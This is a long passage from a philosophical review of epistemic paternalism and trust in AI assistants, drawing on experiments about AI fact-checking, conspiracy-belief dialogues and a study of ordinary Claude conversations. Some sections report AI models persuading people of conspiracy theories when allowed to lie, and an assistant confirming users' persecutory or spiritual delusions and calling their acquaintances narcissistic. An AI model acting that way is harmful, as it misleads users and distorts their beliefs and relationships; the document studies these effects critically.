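| Response | Credence if they agree | Credence if they disagree | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the assistant's reliability as one's credence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
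| Combine both opinions, weighted correctly | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.046 |
| Treat oneself as equally reliable | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.095 |

Combining the user's and the assistant's opinions correctly is slightly better than preemption, where the user defers to the assistant, because the user's opinion carries some information. Users who think they are as reliable as the assistant do about twice as badly as those who defer. Preemption is therefore a good rule for people who badly overrate themselves, but it makes others slightly less accurate. Combining would have no advantage if the assistant had already taken into account everything the user knew.

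### Deferring to AI without giving up your reasons

Lange rejects preemption for AI and argues that its usual problems are worse in that case. Any authority can overlook something that a layperson knows, and users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered their reasons. People who trust a bad authority may also find it hard to notice their mistake, and AI systems give fewer signs of failure than a hesitant or inconsistent human expert. A doctor who defers to a system that returns only a diagnosis also gives up her own medical reasons and gets none in return. This last objection applies better to an opaque image classifier than to an assistant that presents the clinical trials and explains them.

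He proposes that users treat the system's output as a weighty reason to add to their own. In practice they should defer by default, and withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

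Outside these situations the user defers, so Lange's proposal is closer to preemption than its description suggests. The important difference is that users keep their own reasons and watch for exceptions. In the supplement case, someone who takes another medicine has a reason to question a general verdict. They could tell the assistant about the medicine and ask it to reconsider, as Lange also recommends.

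Lange thinks his approach would help keep experts from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. Experts do need their skills for that, but it doesn't follow that they will keep them. If a system is so good that exceptions come up once a year, its users will get very little practice spotting them.

In 2025, Lange judged that few AI systems would easily qualify for this kind of deference. Systems have since become far more capable, but accuracy was only one of his requirements. He also required continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to detect when a condition for withholding trust had arisen, and a more accurate model may still lack both.

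### When the source is far more reliable

Matheson gives an example in which thinking for oneself seems a mistake. Luna, who has taken up nutrition, learns the molecular formula of caffeine from a chemist friend. She could try to work it out from measurements, but she would probably make mistakes and end up further from the truth. Having a better source weakens the case for self-directed inquiry as a way to answer the question.

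Matheson replies that people can defer and still think. He objects only to *mere* deference, in which someone accepts an answer and never examines the reasons. A logic student, Dana, might believe on her professor's word that a rule is valid, and later work out why. She keeps the reliable answer and gains understanding. Examining the reasons also prepares people for new evidence. Bill, for instance, believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine. When he hears that certain studies were seriously flawed, he can't tell whether his source relied on them, as he could have if he had examined the evidence himself.

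These benefits shrink when the source is always available, since Bill could ask an assistant whether the flawed studies matter. Dellsén also doubts that understanding requires people to judge for themselves. Someone could understand how fast a disease spreads by learning from a teacher how the rate depends on the number of people who can still catch it, without questioning anything the teacher says. If Dellsén is right, a user could fully understand the sleep trials while accepting every step of an assistant's explanation on trust. Anyone who thinks this user still lacks something must then value agency separately from understanding.

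The user still has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether to trust the source, however good it is. A user could ask a second assistant whether the first is reliable, but would then have to decide whether to trust the second. A source's reliability about facts may also be a poor reason to defer to it about values. Researchers on the University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project point out that believing a vaccine is safe because an expert said so is very different from accepting an expert's word that the community matters more than the individual.

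To test whether agency is good in itself, we can imagine a user whose assistant is always right, always available and good at explaining. The user accepts everything it tells them. Matheson thinks that a life of almost total outsourcing seems defective even when love of truth motivates it. That reaction may come partly from experience with real sources, which make mistakes and sometimes deliberately mislead people. Without those risks, it is hard to see what the user loses by accepting the formula for caffeine on the assistant's word. The loss seems more serious if they also accept its view of what they owe their parents. Agency may therefore have a value of its own that varies greatly between questions and is probably small for most factual ones.

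Dellsén's own argument for thinking for oneself is that it benefits others. Laypeople trust a consensus of climate scientists because thousands of scientists have evaluated the evidence. If nearly all of them had accepted the conclusion on the word of a small group, their agreement would add nothing to what that group said. The same reasoning applies to doctors who consult an assistant. If the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time on some yes-or-no question, and a hundred doctors repeat its answer, a patient who hears from all of them still has only a 95 per cent chance of getting the right answer. But if three doctors who are each right 80 per cent of the time independently reach the same answer, it has about a 98 per cent chance of being right (assuming both answers were equally likely at the start). Steering every doctor to the assistant's answer could make each doctor more accurate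 but give patients less reason to trust their agreement.

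## Do epistemic gains make a person's life go better?

A person can be epistemically better off but worse off overall. A patient who learns exactly what an operation involves may gain true beliefs, understand the procedure and be able to judge the surgeon's advice. But Bullock cites evidence that informed patients sometimes suffer more anxiety, pain and complications after surgery than uninformed ones. Hearing about a drug's side effects can also bring them on, which is known as the "nocebo" effect.

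Bullock argues that this presents epistemic paternalists with a dilemma. Defenders of ordinary paternalism can appeal to wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for them, which almost everyone agrees matters. The value of an epistemic gain is less obvious. It might matter because it serves wellbeing, a view Bullock calls eudaimonic epistemic paternalism. Or it might matter even if it doesn't improve the person's life, which she calls strict epistemic paternalism. She thinks the eudaimonic view is just ordinary paternalism, and the strict view gives too much weight to knowledge.

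### When ignorance serves a person better

Someone who values epistemic gains for the sake of wellbeing should sometimes prefer people to be ignorant or mistaken. If a doctor gives a patient sugar pills and calls them a painkiller, the patient may feel better because of the false belief. (Bullock takes the deception to be necessary for the effect.) People with an unrealistically flattering view of themselves may be less prone to depression and more likely to succeed, which is a reason to leave their illusions alone or even encourage them.

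Her political example is the US "war on drugs", in which officials spread false claims that marijuana creates "crazed killers" and that crack cocaine is instantly addictive. Critics say these claims did more harm than good. But if the claims had kept people off drugs and improved their lives, a eudaimonic paternalist could not have objected to them merely for making people's beliefs less accurate.

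A eudaimonic paternalist might try to rule out such cases by allowing interference only when it improves what people know. Bullock compares this to a "good night's sleep" paternalism that allows interference only to help people sleep. If sleep matters because of what it adds to a life, singling it out is arbitrary. She grants that knowledge contributes far more to most lives than, say, dental health does, but a rule that singles out knowledge would be just as arbitrary.

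One reply is to accept all this. The philosopher Patrick Bondy thinks that justified epistemic paternalism can be a kind of ordinary paternalism, according to Bernal and Axtell's summary of his chapter in a 2020 collection they edited. In his example, a legislator has been avoiding a report on climate change, and a colleague corners them during a coffee break with a bullet-point summary. The colleague wants the legislator to have true beliefs because they will lead to better policy. That seems a sensible reason, but it would be an equally good reason to tell a lie that led to better policy. The example also resembles the jury case, since most of the people who benefit are members of the public.

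Pang (2024), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology*, objects that Bullock's idea of flourishing is too thin. Pang holds that epistemic goods are part of a flourishing life as well as a means to one. Bullock had allowed for this possibility but thinks the problem remains. Even if knowledge is part of a good life, so is freedom from pain, and a large gain in comfort can outweigh a small loss of knowledge.

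Pang's point affects how a doctor should think about the sugar pills. If knowledge is only a means to wellbeing, a false belief that does no further harm doesn't leave the patient worse off. But if knowledge is part of wellbeing, misleading patients about their treatment may by itself leave them worse off in one respect, and the relief from the pills has to outweigh that loss.

Another veritist reply is that accuracy serves wellbeing better over a lifetime than it seems to in single cases. Someone who overrates their grasp of tax law may feel good about it and then lose a lot of money. Teenagers who discover that officials lied about marijuana may ignore true warnings about heroin. This reply is probably right about many illusions, but it depends on their actual effects, and Bullock can choose cases without such harms. A sugar pill that eases one headache is unlikely to ruin anyone's judgment.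 The veritist could add that a single false belief is a small loss among thousands of true ones, but that makes the sugar pill easier to justify.

### Physics lectures for a sleeper

A strict paternalist can say that the doctor has made the patient epistemically worse off, however much better the patient feels. But it is unclear whether epistemic value, apart from wellbeing, is ever large enough to justify interfering with someone. Bullock imagines someone playing you lectures on quantum mechanics while you sleep, with good reason to expect that you will absorb them. You have no interest in the subject, and knowing about it will make no difference to your life. You would wake up with more true beliefs, but you could fairly object to what that person did.

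Veritists who follow Goldman can answer that you have gained nothing, since quantum mechanics doesn't interest you. Bullock considers a similar restriction, that interference must fit the person's own informed or rational goals as an inquirer. But she thinks you could rightly complain about the interference even if you had wanted to learn quantum mechanics, in which case you would have gained by Goldman's measure.

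The lectures in that case may seem wrong for a simpler reason. Whoever played them could have asked you the day before, and your consent would have achieved everything that secrecy did. The professor who withholds the solution to Hilbert's third problem could not ask her student whether he wants it without revealing that it exists. Her case is a fairer test of how much epistemic value matters, and her interference is much easier to defend than the lectures.

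Someone who cares about understanding can also object that a sleeper who absorbs sentences about quantum mechanics has only memorised them. This is a good reason not to judge the value of understanding by this case. But we could suppose instead that the sleeper wakes up able to solve problems in the subject, and many people would still object to the lectures.

Croce replies to Bullock by defending a narrower range of interferences, those that make people better able to run their own lives. He is happy to give up the physics lectures, which don't do this. He still defends Mary's decision to confront Sarah about the CIA, even if it damages Sarah's family relationships and leaves her life worse overall, because Sarah can now choose for herself how to look after her wellbeing. This defence of Mary is plausible, but it gives Sarah's new beliefs weight beyond their epistemic value, because they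 give her more control over her life.

Another option is to allow interference only when it improves both what people know and how their lives go. Bullock objects that this would make ordinary paternalism unjustifiable, since a seat-belt law saves people's lives without teaching them anything. Pang answers that epistemic paternalists are not concerned with other kinds of paternalism. They could apply the rule only to interference with people's inquiries. It would then not cover seat belts, but it would forbid both the sugar pills and the physics lectures. Its defenders would still need to explain why a doctor should withhold relief from a patient in pain just because the relief comes with a false belief.

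### Three reasons to correct a pension forecast

Pritchard makes the options clearer by separating the reasons someone might have for improving another person's beliefs. Suppose that people misjudge their finances in old age because of a common bias. A government could present the question to them slightly differently, without their explicit consent, and they would then judge correctly. It might do this for any of three reasons, which Pritchard treats as three kinds of paternalism:

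- Quasi-epistemic: people who judge correctly will be better off in retirement. Their correct judgments are only a means to that.
- Modest epistemic: people will gain an epistemic good, such as understanding, that is worth having for itself. Its value is not purely epistemic, because it also belongs to a flourishing life.
- Robust epistemic: people will gain something of epistemic value, and this would be reason enough even if it did them no other good.

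Pritchard sets the quasi-epistemic kind aside because it raises no special questions for epistemology. He expects the robust kind to be the most controversial. Its defenders have to show that being epistemically good is a way of being good at all, which is not true of every standard of goodness. Hannibal Lecter is a good serial killer, cunning and inventive, but this does not make his acts good in any respect that matters. Being a good train spotter may not matter either. Freedom plainly matters, so it would be strange to limit it for the sake of something unimportant.

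Pritchard tentatively argues that epistemic goodness does matter. If all you knew about an act was that it would lead to more true belief, you would have at least a slight reason to think it good, whereas you would have no such reason if all you knew was that it would advance the aims of serial killers. He expects many people to be unpersuaded. Those who accept the argument still have to show that the epistemic gain is large enough to make up for the lost freedom, which the physics lectures suggest is difficult.

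The modest kind is easier to defend because it does not depend on this argument. Pritchard concludes from his argument about achievements that understanding is part of a good life. If he is right, its value clearly counts alongside the value of freedom. The benefits still have to outweigh the drawbacks in each case, but he points out that people who understand their situation and options may be freer in the long run, which could make up for some of the freedom they lost.

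This defence does not cover every interference that makes people more accurate. If the new wording leads people to the right pension forecast without showing them why it is right, they gain a true belief but very little understanding. The government would then have to justify the wording with the quasi-epistemic reason, that people will be less poor. To use the modest reason, it would also have to improve their understanding, perhaps by showing them how savings grow over forty years.

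The modest paternalist also has to concede to Bullock that there can be no general rule against comforting falsehoods, because if understanding matters as part of a good life, other parts of a good life can sometimes outweigh it. This concession seems acceptable, since few people who want to improve what others know also believe that nothing else could ever justify interfering, or that knowledge should always take priority. But they do have to consider cases like the sugar pills on their merits.

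### Alignment or balancing

Good intentions are not enough to justify an interference. Bullock imagines someone who believes that a malevolent force reverses whatever he tells people. He tells you that smoking is harmless, expecting you to end up believing that it is harmful. He wants to improve your beliefs but has no good reason to think he will. Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition rules out such cases by requiring evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit.

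An interference can meet this condition and still be a bad idea. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that controls the media and the schools so completely that it can remove all misleading information and make people use the most reliable scientific methods in almost everything they do. This might do wonders for the accuracy of people's beliefs, but there would be strong reasons not to give any government so much power. Philosophers have proposed two ways of taking such reasons into account:

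- Balancing: an interference is justified only if the reasons in favour of it, epistemic and otherwise, outweigh the reasons against it.
- Alignment: an interference is justified only if no non-epistemic reason counts against it.

Ahlstrom-Vij prefers alignment because balancing often requires us to compare things that have no common unit. For example, we would struggle to say how much accuracy makes up for a given amount of distress. As Croce explains, alignment requires only that the interferer know whether each reason favors or opposes interfering, not how strong it is.

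Bullock tests the two conditions on Daphne, who is considering children and may have up to a one in four chance of having a child with Tay-Sachs disease, a severe inherited illness. She takes a genetic test, becomes pregnant, and then decides that she no longer wants the result, because she intends to take responsibility for her child whatever happens. She becomes more anxious as the pregnancy goes on. Her doctor knows that she does not carry the trait, so her child cannot have the disease.

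Under alignment, the doctor may not tell Daphne, because her wish not to know is a non-epistemic reason against it. Bullock thinks this is the wrong result and that the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh the harm. Croce describes a similar case, in which a bone-marrow donor with a tendency to hypochondria asks not to hear about any side effects, and the operation goes perfectly. In both cases, alignment lets a fairly weak reason defeat several strong ones.

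Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that there are such exceptions but thinks they are unusual. Bullock answers that competent adults' personal sovereignty, their right to decide matters that mainly affect themselves, is always a reason against interfering with them for their own good. If she is right, the alignment condition forbids all such interference, including the interventions that Ahlstrom-Vij wants to defend. She concludes that epistemic paternalists should keep the balancing condition.

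Her argument against alignment is strong, but Daphne's case gives little support to the idea that epistemic gains can justify interference. Suppose that Daphne gives the disease a credence of 0.25. Her Brier penalty on that question is about 0.06, and hearing the result would reduce it to zero. The improvement would be the same if she were calm, but few people would then want the doctor to override her wishes. Telling her is so tempting because it would end months of needless fear. The doctor would be weighing her relief against her request, and accuracy would make little difference.

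Alignment also preserves patients' ability to choose not to know. Doctors who balance the reasons case by case will tend to break requests not to hear a result when the news is good and respect them when it is bad. Once patients know this, someone who has made such a request and hears nothing will fear the worst. Alignment avoids this because the doctor stays silent in both cases. Someone who prefers balancing can take account of the effect on other patients, but only by weighing a policy for all of them instead of the good it would do to tell Daphne.

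### Counting several measures at once

The same choice arises when we count more than one epistemic good. Like the alignment condition, a "no worse" rule would allow an interference only if it left the person no worse off on any measure. A trade-off rule would let gains on one measure make up for losses on another, as balancing does. The table applies both rules to three interventions, using invented scores for how much better or worse off each leaves the person compared with doing nothing.

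| Intervention | True belief | Understanding | Agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an unreliable book from a library reader | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Explain a chess problem to a friend who wanted to solve it alone | +2 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Withhold a known solution from a mathematics student | −1 | +3 | +1 | +3 |

If only true belief counts, both rules allow us to hide the book and explain the chess problem, but neither allows the professor to withhold the solution. If understanding also counts, the "no worse" rule forbids hiding the book too, because the reader loses a chance to learn what makes a source unreliable. If agency counts as well, that rule also forbids explaining the chess problem, so it forbids all three interventions. Adding a measure can never make this rule allow an intervention it already forbids. At most, an intervention that previously made no difference can now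 count as an improvement.

The trade-off rule has almost the opposite effect. With equal weights, the professor may withhold the solution once understanding counts, because a gain of three outweighs a loss of one. All three interventions are still acceptable when we add agency. Each new measure gives the interferer another possible benefit to set against the losses, but it can also add a loss. If agency counted double, the total would fall to −1 for explaining the chess problem and to zero for hiding the book.

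Whether people who think that understanding and agency matter as well as truth should favor more interference or less therefore depends on how they combine the measures. Pritchard expects that anyone who values several epistemic goods will have to trade some of them off against others. Someone who wants agency to protect people from interference would do better with the "no worse" rule, at least for agency, because under a trade-off a large enough gain in accuracy can always outweigh a loss of agency. But the rule becomes very restrictive as more measures are added, and in this example it forbids even the professor's decision, which has the highest total.

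Another problem with trade-offs is that the same gain can be counted twice when measures overlap. When you explain the chess problem, your friend gains true beliefs about why the winning move works, and these might count once as true beliefs and again as part of his understanding. That would make the interference look better than it is. The "no worse" rule avoids this, because a measure that only repeats another rules out no further cases.

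Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition is similar but stricter, since everyone affected has to be highly likely to gain. Pang notes that Ahlstrom-Vij words the condition to cover everyone affected but seems to apply it only to the people interfered with. The only epistemic gain Ahlstrom-Vij counts is in true belief, so in either form the condition doesn't also require gains in understanding or epistemic agency. Suppose a librarian hides the unreliable book from ten readers. If one of them is a historian who would have spotted its errors and learned from them, the librarian fails the test, however much the other nine gain. If all ten are highly likely to end up with more true beliefs, the librarian passes, even if all of them lose some understanding and some practice at judging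 books.

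## What happens to users when an assistant corrects their beliefs?

That table used invented scores, but researchers have begun to measure how real people change after using an AI assistant. Most experiments test accuracy straight after the conversation, which measures true belief. Some also test people days or weeks later, on new questions and without the assistant, which comes closer to testing understanding. Epistemic agency is harder to measure, so researchers mostly rely on indirect signs, such as how many different ways people try to check a claim.

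### Checking claims with and without an assistant

The *Althea* experiment enrolled 961 American adults and tested them twice, about ten days apart. They judged whether claims from the news were supported or refuted, or whether there was too little evidence to say. One claim was that the language app Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson (it had). There were four groups:

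- AI verdict: a fact-checking system, also named Althea, gave a verdict with its evidence and sources.
- Guided exploration: participants chose which checks Althea ran, such as looking into the source or finding earlier fact-checks, and said what they thought after each one.
- Self-search: participants checked the claim themselves, using any websites or tools they liked.
- Control: participants read unrelated news.

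At the second session nobody had Althea's help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Straight after | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict | 84.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| Guided exploration | 83.5 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Self-search | 73.2 | not tested | 77.1 |
| Control | 59.1 | 49.3 | 61.4 |

The first two columns measure true belief. Using Althea raised accuracy by about 25 points compared with the control group, but among people who took part in both sessions, the lead on the original claims soon shrank from 26 or 27 points to 8 or 9. Their confidence in their answers also fell, so at least they did not remain sure of things they had forgotten.

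The last column shows whether people had become better at judging claims in general. The two groups that had used Althea did no better than people who had only read the news. (It is safer to compare groups within a column than to compare columns, because the control group also did better on the new claims than on the old ones. The new claims may have been easier, or seeing a claim before may have distorted people's judgment of it.)

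Users who went through guided exploration judged new claims no more accurately than users who were simply given a verdict. The researchers designed the guided version so that users would choose their own route through the evidence and form a view before Althea summed up. If exercising judgment this way builds skill, the guided group should have done better on new claims. The result therefore counts against the hope that supporting people's agency will also make them more accurate.

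One possible explanation is that guided exploration often revealed the answer. In a sample conversation, a participant asks whether anyone has fact-checked the Duolingo claim, and Althea replies that the fact-checking site Snopes rated it true. Professional fact-checkers had already judged nearly all the claims in the experiment, so participants could usually find a verdict without weighing much evidence. The result therefore counts against one form of guidance, used in a single session. An assistant might do better if it withheld the answer about the supplement until the user had tried to find the flaw in the trial, but this experiment gives no particular reason to expect that.

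The researchers also counted the kinds of check people used, a rough sign of agency. People in the guided group used about four of the five kinds, and those in the verdict group used about three. But using more kinds did not predict greater accuracy ten days later. The researchers say that the guided group kept up its habit of checking, but they measured persistence by the size of the change since the first session, whatever its direction, so a large figure could mean that people had stopped checking.

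### Did searching alone teach people more?

People in the self-search group, who did their own checking, scored 77.1 per cent on new claims and were the only ones who did better than the control group. This suggests that agency is a means to truth, but the comparison is weak for several reasons.

The researchers randomly assigned people to the other three groups but recruited the self-search group later. It was similar to the others in age, gender, education and political party, but it could have differed in ways nobody measured. Only 45.8 per cent of its members returned for the second session, compared with 67 to 75 per cent in the other groups. Those who returned were somewhat better educated than those who did not, and had been slightly more accurate in the first session (75.8 per cent against 71.0, a difference that could be due to chance).

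To see how much the dropouts might matter, the researchers removed enough of the group's top scorers to make up for its lower return rate. This deliberately harsh test reduced the group's average to between 63 and 67 per cent, depending on the comparison group. That was still higher than the other groups' scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. For the advantage to disappear completely, the dropouts would have had to score only 43 to 48 per cent, well below even the control group.

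The size of the advantage is also hard to explain. Participants were supposed to judge the new claims without any tools, and it is not obvious why practice at searching should make people so much better at that. Those who returned scored about the same on the new claims as they had when they could search. Since they took the test online, some may have searched again. The researchers did not log which sources the group used in the first session either. The instructions allowed any tool, so some of these "unaided" participants could have asked a chatbot.

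However, the *Althea* paper cites earlier research in which searching online to evaluate false claims made people more likely to believe them.

A veritist's verdict on the experiment depends heavily on this uncertain figure. Suppose one person relies on Althea, and is right 84 per cent of the time when it is available and 60.8 per cent when it is not. Another has learned by searching and is right 77.1 per cent of the time. The person who relies on Althea does better only if it is available for more than about 70 per cent of the claims they meet. But if the searcher's accuracy is 64.9 per cent, one of the researchers' reduced averages, that threshold falls to about 18 per cent. Someone who carries an assistant on their phone would easily meet the lower threshold, and might well meet the higher one.

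### What new claims can and can't test

Scores on new claims are only a proxy for understanding, because participants picked one of three answers and did not have to explain their choice. Six of the ten claims in the first session were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have got 60 per cent right without understanding anything. If the new claims had a similar mix, someone who rejected them all would have scored about as well as the control group.

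The test could also miss understanding that participants had gained. Much of what Althea demonstrates is how to trace a claim to its source and find out whether anyone has checked it. A participant could have learned this and been unable to use it in a test without tools. Someone might also understand exactly why a claim about mosquito nets is false and still know too little about international relations to judge one about chemical weapons.

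In a better test, participants would explain what is wrong with a piece of evidence, and researchers would then see whether they noticed the same flaw elsewhere, as in the back-pain cream example. Participants could search if searching was part of what they had learned. Researchers would also need to check the explanations, since people can feel that they understand when they don't. In interviews before the main experiment, one participant said that after using Althea they knew both the answer and why they believed it. The later results suggest that this feeling may not lead to better judgments.

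### A month of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, built on the 2024 OpenAI model GPT-4o. Afterwards, they judged those items again and then judged some new ones without the chatbot.

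With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose by about 21 points. When they started with a wrong answer, they changed it in 81 per cent of conversations, and they almost never abandoned a correct one. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants had little reason to distrust it. By the true-belief measure, the conversations were very successful.

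When people judged new items alone after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. The researchers suggest that people may have come to depend on the AI and become less vigilant.

The study can't show that the AI caused this decline because, as the researchers acknowledge, it had no group that judged news for a month without AI. Participants might have become bored or put in less effort, or the later items may have been harder. The whole study used only 49 items, and its statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not for the difficulty of each item, so a few unusually convincing fakes in week 4 could have produced much the same pattern. The final sample also left out 38 of the 105 people who had signed up, most of them because they dropped out.

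Another result counts against a lasting loss of skill. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, and this accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. If they had been losing the ability to spot fakes, this accuracy should also have fallen clearly. Tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session, or a reliance on the AI that soon wore off, would fit the results better. The researchers mention fatigue and think that people partly recovered between sessions.

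The study better supports the more modest conclusion that a month of accurate corrections did not make people noticeably better at spotting fakes. The uncertainty around the 6.8-point fall allows for an improvement of at most about 2 points. This assumes that the items were equally hard each time.

The researchers also looked for styles of conversation that might help people learn. Participants tended to do better afterwards on fake items they judged alone when the chatbot had asked guiding questions, and worse when it had asked how confident they were. This suggests that option (d) in the supplement case, leading the person through the trials with questions, might teach them something. But the researchers compared about twenty styles with several outcomes, so a few such correlations would probably appear by chance. *Althea* randomly assigned people to guidance or a verdict, so its disappointing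 result is better evidence.

Skills can also decline in other fields. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used an AI tool to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without the tool.

### Conspiracy beliefs that stayed lower

Some corrections do last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, answering their reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. People also became less likely to believe other conspiracy theories they had not discussed. This is an epistemic spillover like the one in Mustard's case, but a helpful one, provided those theories were also false.

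In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems with the study's data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The effect still looks real. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data that September, covering 2,044 believers, and the main results were essentially unchanged. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

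Later experiments have begun to explain it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. Participants rated their belief in their chosen theory from 0 to 100, and the figures are the drop in that rating straight after the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
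| AI told to inform people, without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade people without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| *Experiment 2* | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| A single message tailored to the participant | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

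Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The facts seem to matter more than a friendly manner or a long exchange. Who people think they are talking to may not matter much either. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was human.

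The outcome here is true belief, assuming the theories are false. On Goldman's measure, the standard conversation in the second experiment raised people's average credence in the truth from about 0.20 to 0.34. The gain is clear, but the average participant was still far from accurate, and only 23 per cent of those who began by thinking their theory probably true ended up thinking it probably false.

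Removing the facts made the conversations much less effective, which suggests that many people changed their minds because of the evidence, as doxastic justification requires. If they had simply deferred to the AI or responded to its tone, removing the facts should have made little difference. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversations also worked well on those who trusted it less.

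Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken the effect, and most of the benefit remained. This matters for interferers who say they have to hide what they are doing. A moderate loss is still possible, because the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect.

These corrections lasted for two months, while most of *Althea*'s gains disappeared within ten days, perhaps partly because people cared about the subject. They had chosen the conspiracy theories, explained why they believed them and received replies to those reasons. *Althea* supplied the claims, and few participants are likely to have had strong feelings about Duolingo's German lessons. For Goldman, forgetting answers that never interested them may be no great loss. The studies also measured different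 outcomes. It is much easier to forget whether a headline was true than to regain full confidence in a theory after its main evidence has been discredited.

Neither conspiracy study tested whether people could find the flaws in a new theory on their own. A user might keep an accurate belief about the moon landings for years and still accept the next theory that came with equally impressive evidence.

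### When the assistant argues for something false

If facts persuade people, false claims that look like facts might persuade them too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory. The researchers instructed AI models to argue for or against the theory and allowed them to lie.

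The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Truth still seemed to help in some ways. Arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. The accurate conversations also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the misleading ones had little effect on them.

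The outcome is again true belief, but the experiments make the earlier evidence about justification less reassuring. A user who gives up a false belief because an assistant presented good evidence seems to have responded to reasons. But if invented evidence would have persuaded the same user just as well, they are as dependent on their source as Fratantonio's gullible reader, Jenny. The comparison between studies is imperfect, because these participants were undecided, while those in the other conspiracy studies already believed a theory. Still, it suggests that the accuracy of people's beliefs after such a conversation depends mainly on the accuracy of the assistant.

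A veritist might be content with that, as long as the assistant is accurate. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards protect users' beliefs without making users better at protecting themselves, so someone who values agency as protection against bad sources would still want people to learn to question an assistant's evidence.

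### What happens in ordinary conversations

Participants in experiments talk about topics that researchers have planned. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used software to rate the conversations without reading users' messages themselves, and looked for three kinds of risk:

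- reality distortion, where the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs;
- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant;
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values.

Reality distortion concerns true belief. Value judgment distortion is closer to epistemic agency, because the assistant forms a judgment that the user could have formed. Action distortion goes beyond beliefs to how people run their lives. None of these three distortions measures understanding.

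Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was reality distortion, which Anthropic estimates occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. That would be about 1,150 conversations in the sample, which came from one week in December 2025. In some, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a special spiritual identity. In others, it called people the user knew "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. The risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

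These figures mostly describe what could have happened, because the researchers could see what the assistant wrote but usually not what the user went on to believe or do. The exceptions included users who adopted conspiracy theories the assistant had endorsed and then acted on them. Others regretted sending messages it had drafted, including one who said "it wasn't me".

We can't tell from the study whether users were better or worse off on balance, because it did not measure how many false beliefs the assistant corrected. It also did not compare them with people who took the same problems to a search engine or to a friend, who might also be quick to call somebody's former partner a narcissist. The study does show that harmful conversations happen outside the laboratory, and it gives an idea of how often an assistant creates a serious risk of them.

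Sharma and colleagues' definitions also differ from those behind the experiments because they do not treat a lost skill as harmful in itself. On their view, someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost nothing that matters, unless they needed that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Whether users still need to be able to check facts themselves depends on how good and how available the assistant is. A user who could no longer tell when the assistant was wrong would have lost something that matters even on this definition.

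### Can users tell whether they are better off?

Several of these studies suggest that users' answers would be unreliable if a developer asked them whether an assistant had helped. A developer might prefer this method because testing people again after ten days or a month is expensive. In ordinary Claude conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the researchers' software had flagged a moderate or severe risk. In the conspiracy experiments, people who talked to the misleading AI rated it as more informative and collaborative than other participants rated the accurate one. They also reported more trust in AI afterwards.

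High ratings don't show that a conversation did harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may really want to defer, and users can be grateful for help with a difficult message even if they could have written it themselves. Low ratings may be equally uninformative. The lowest-rated session in *Althea*, at 3.5 out of 5, was the second self-search session, in which people judged five unfamiliar claims without help and did better than any other group.

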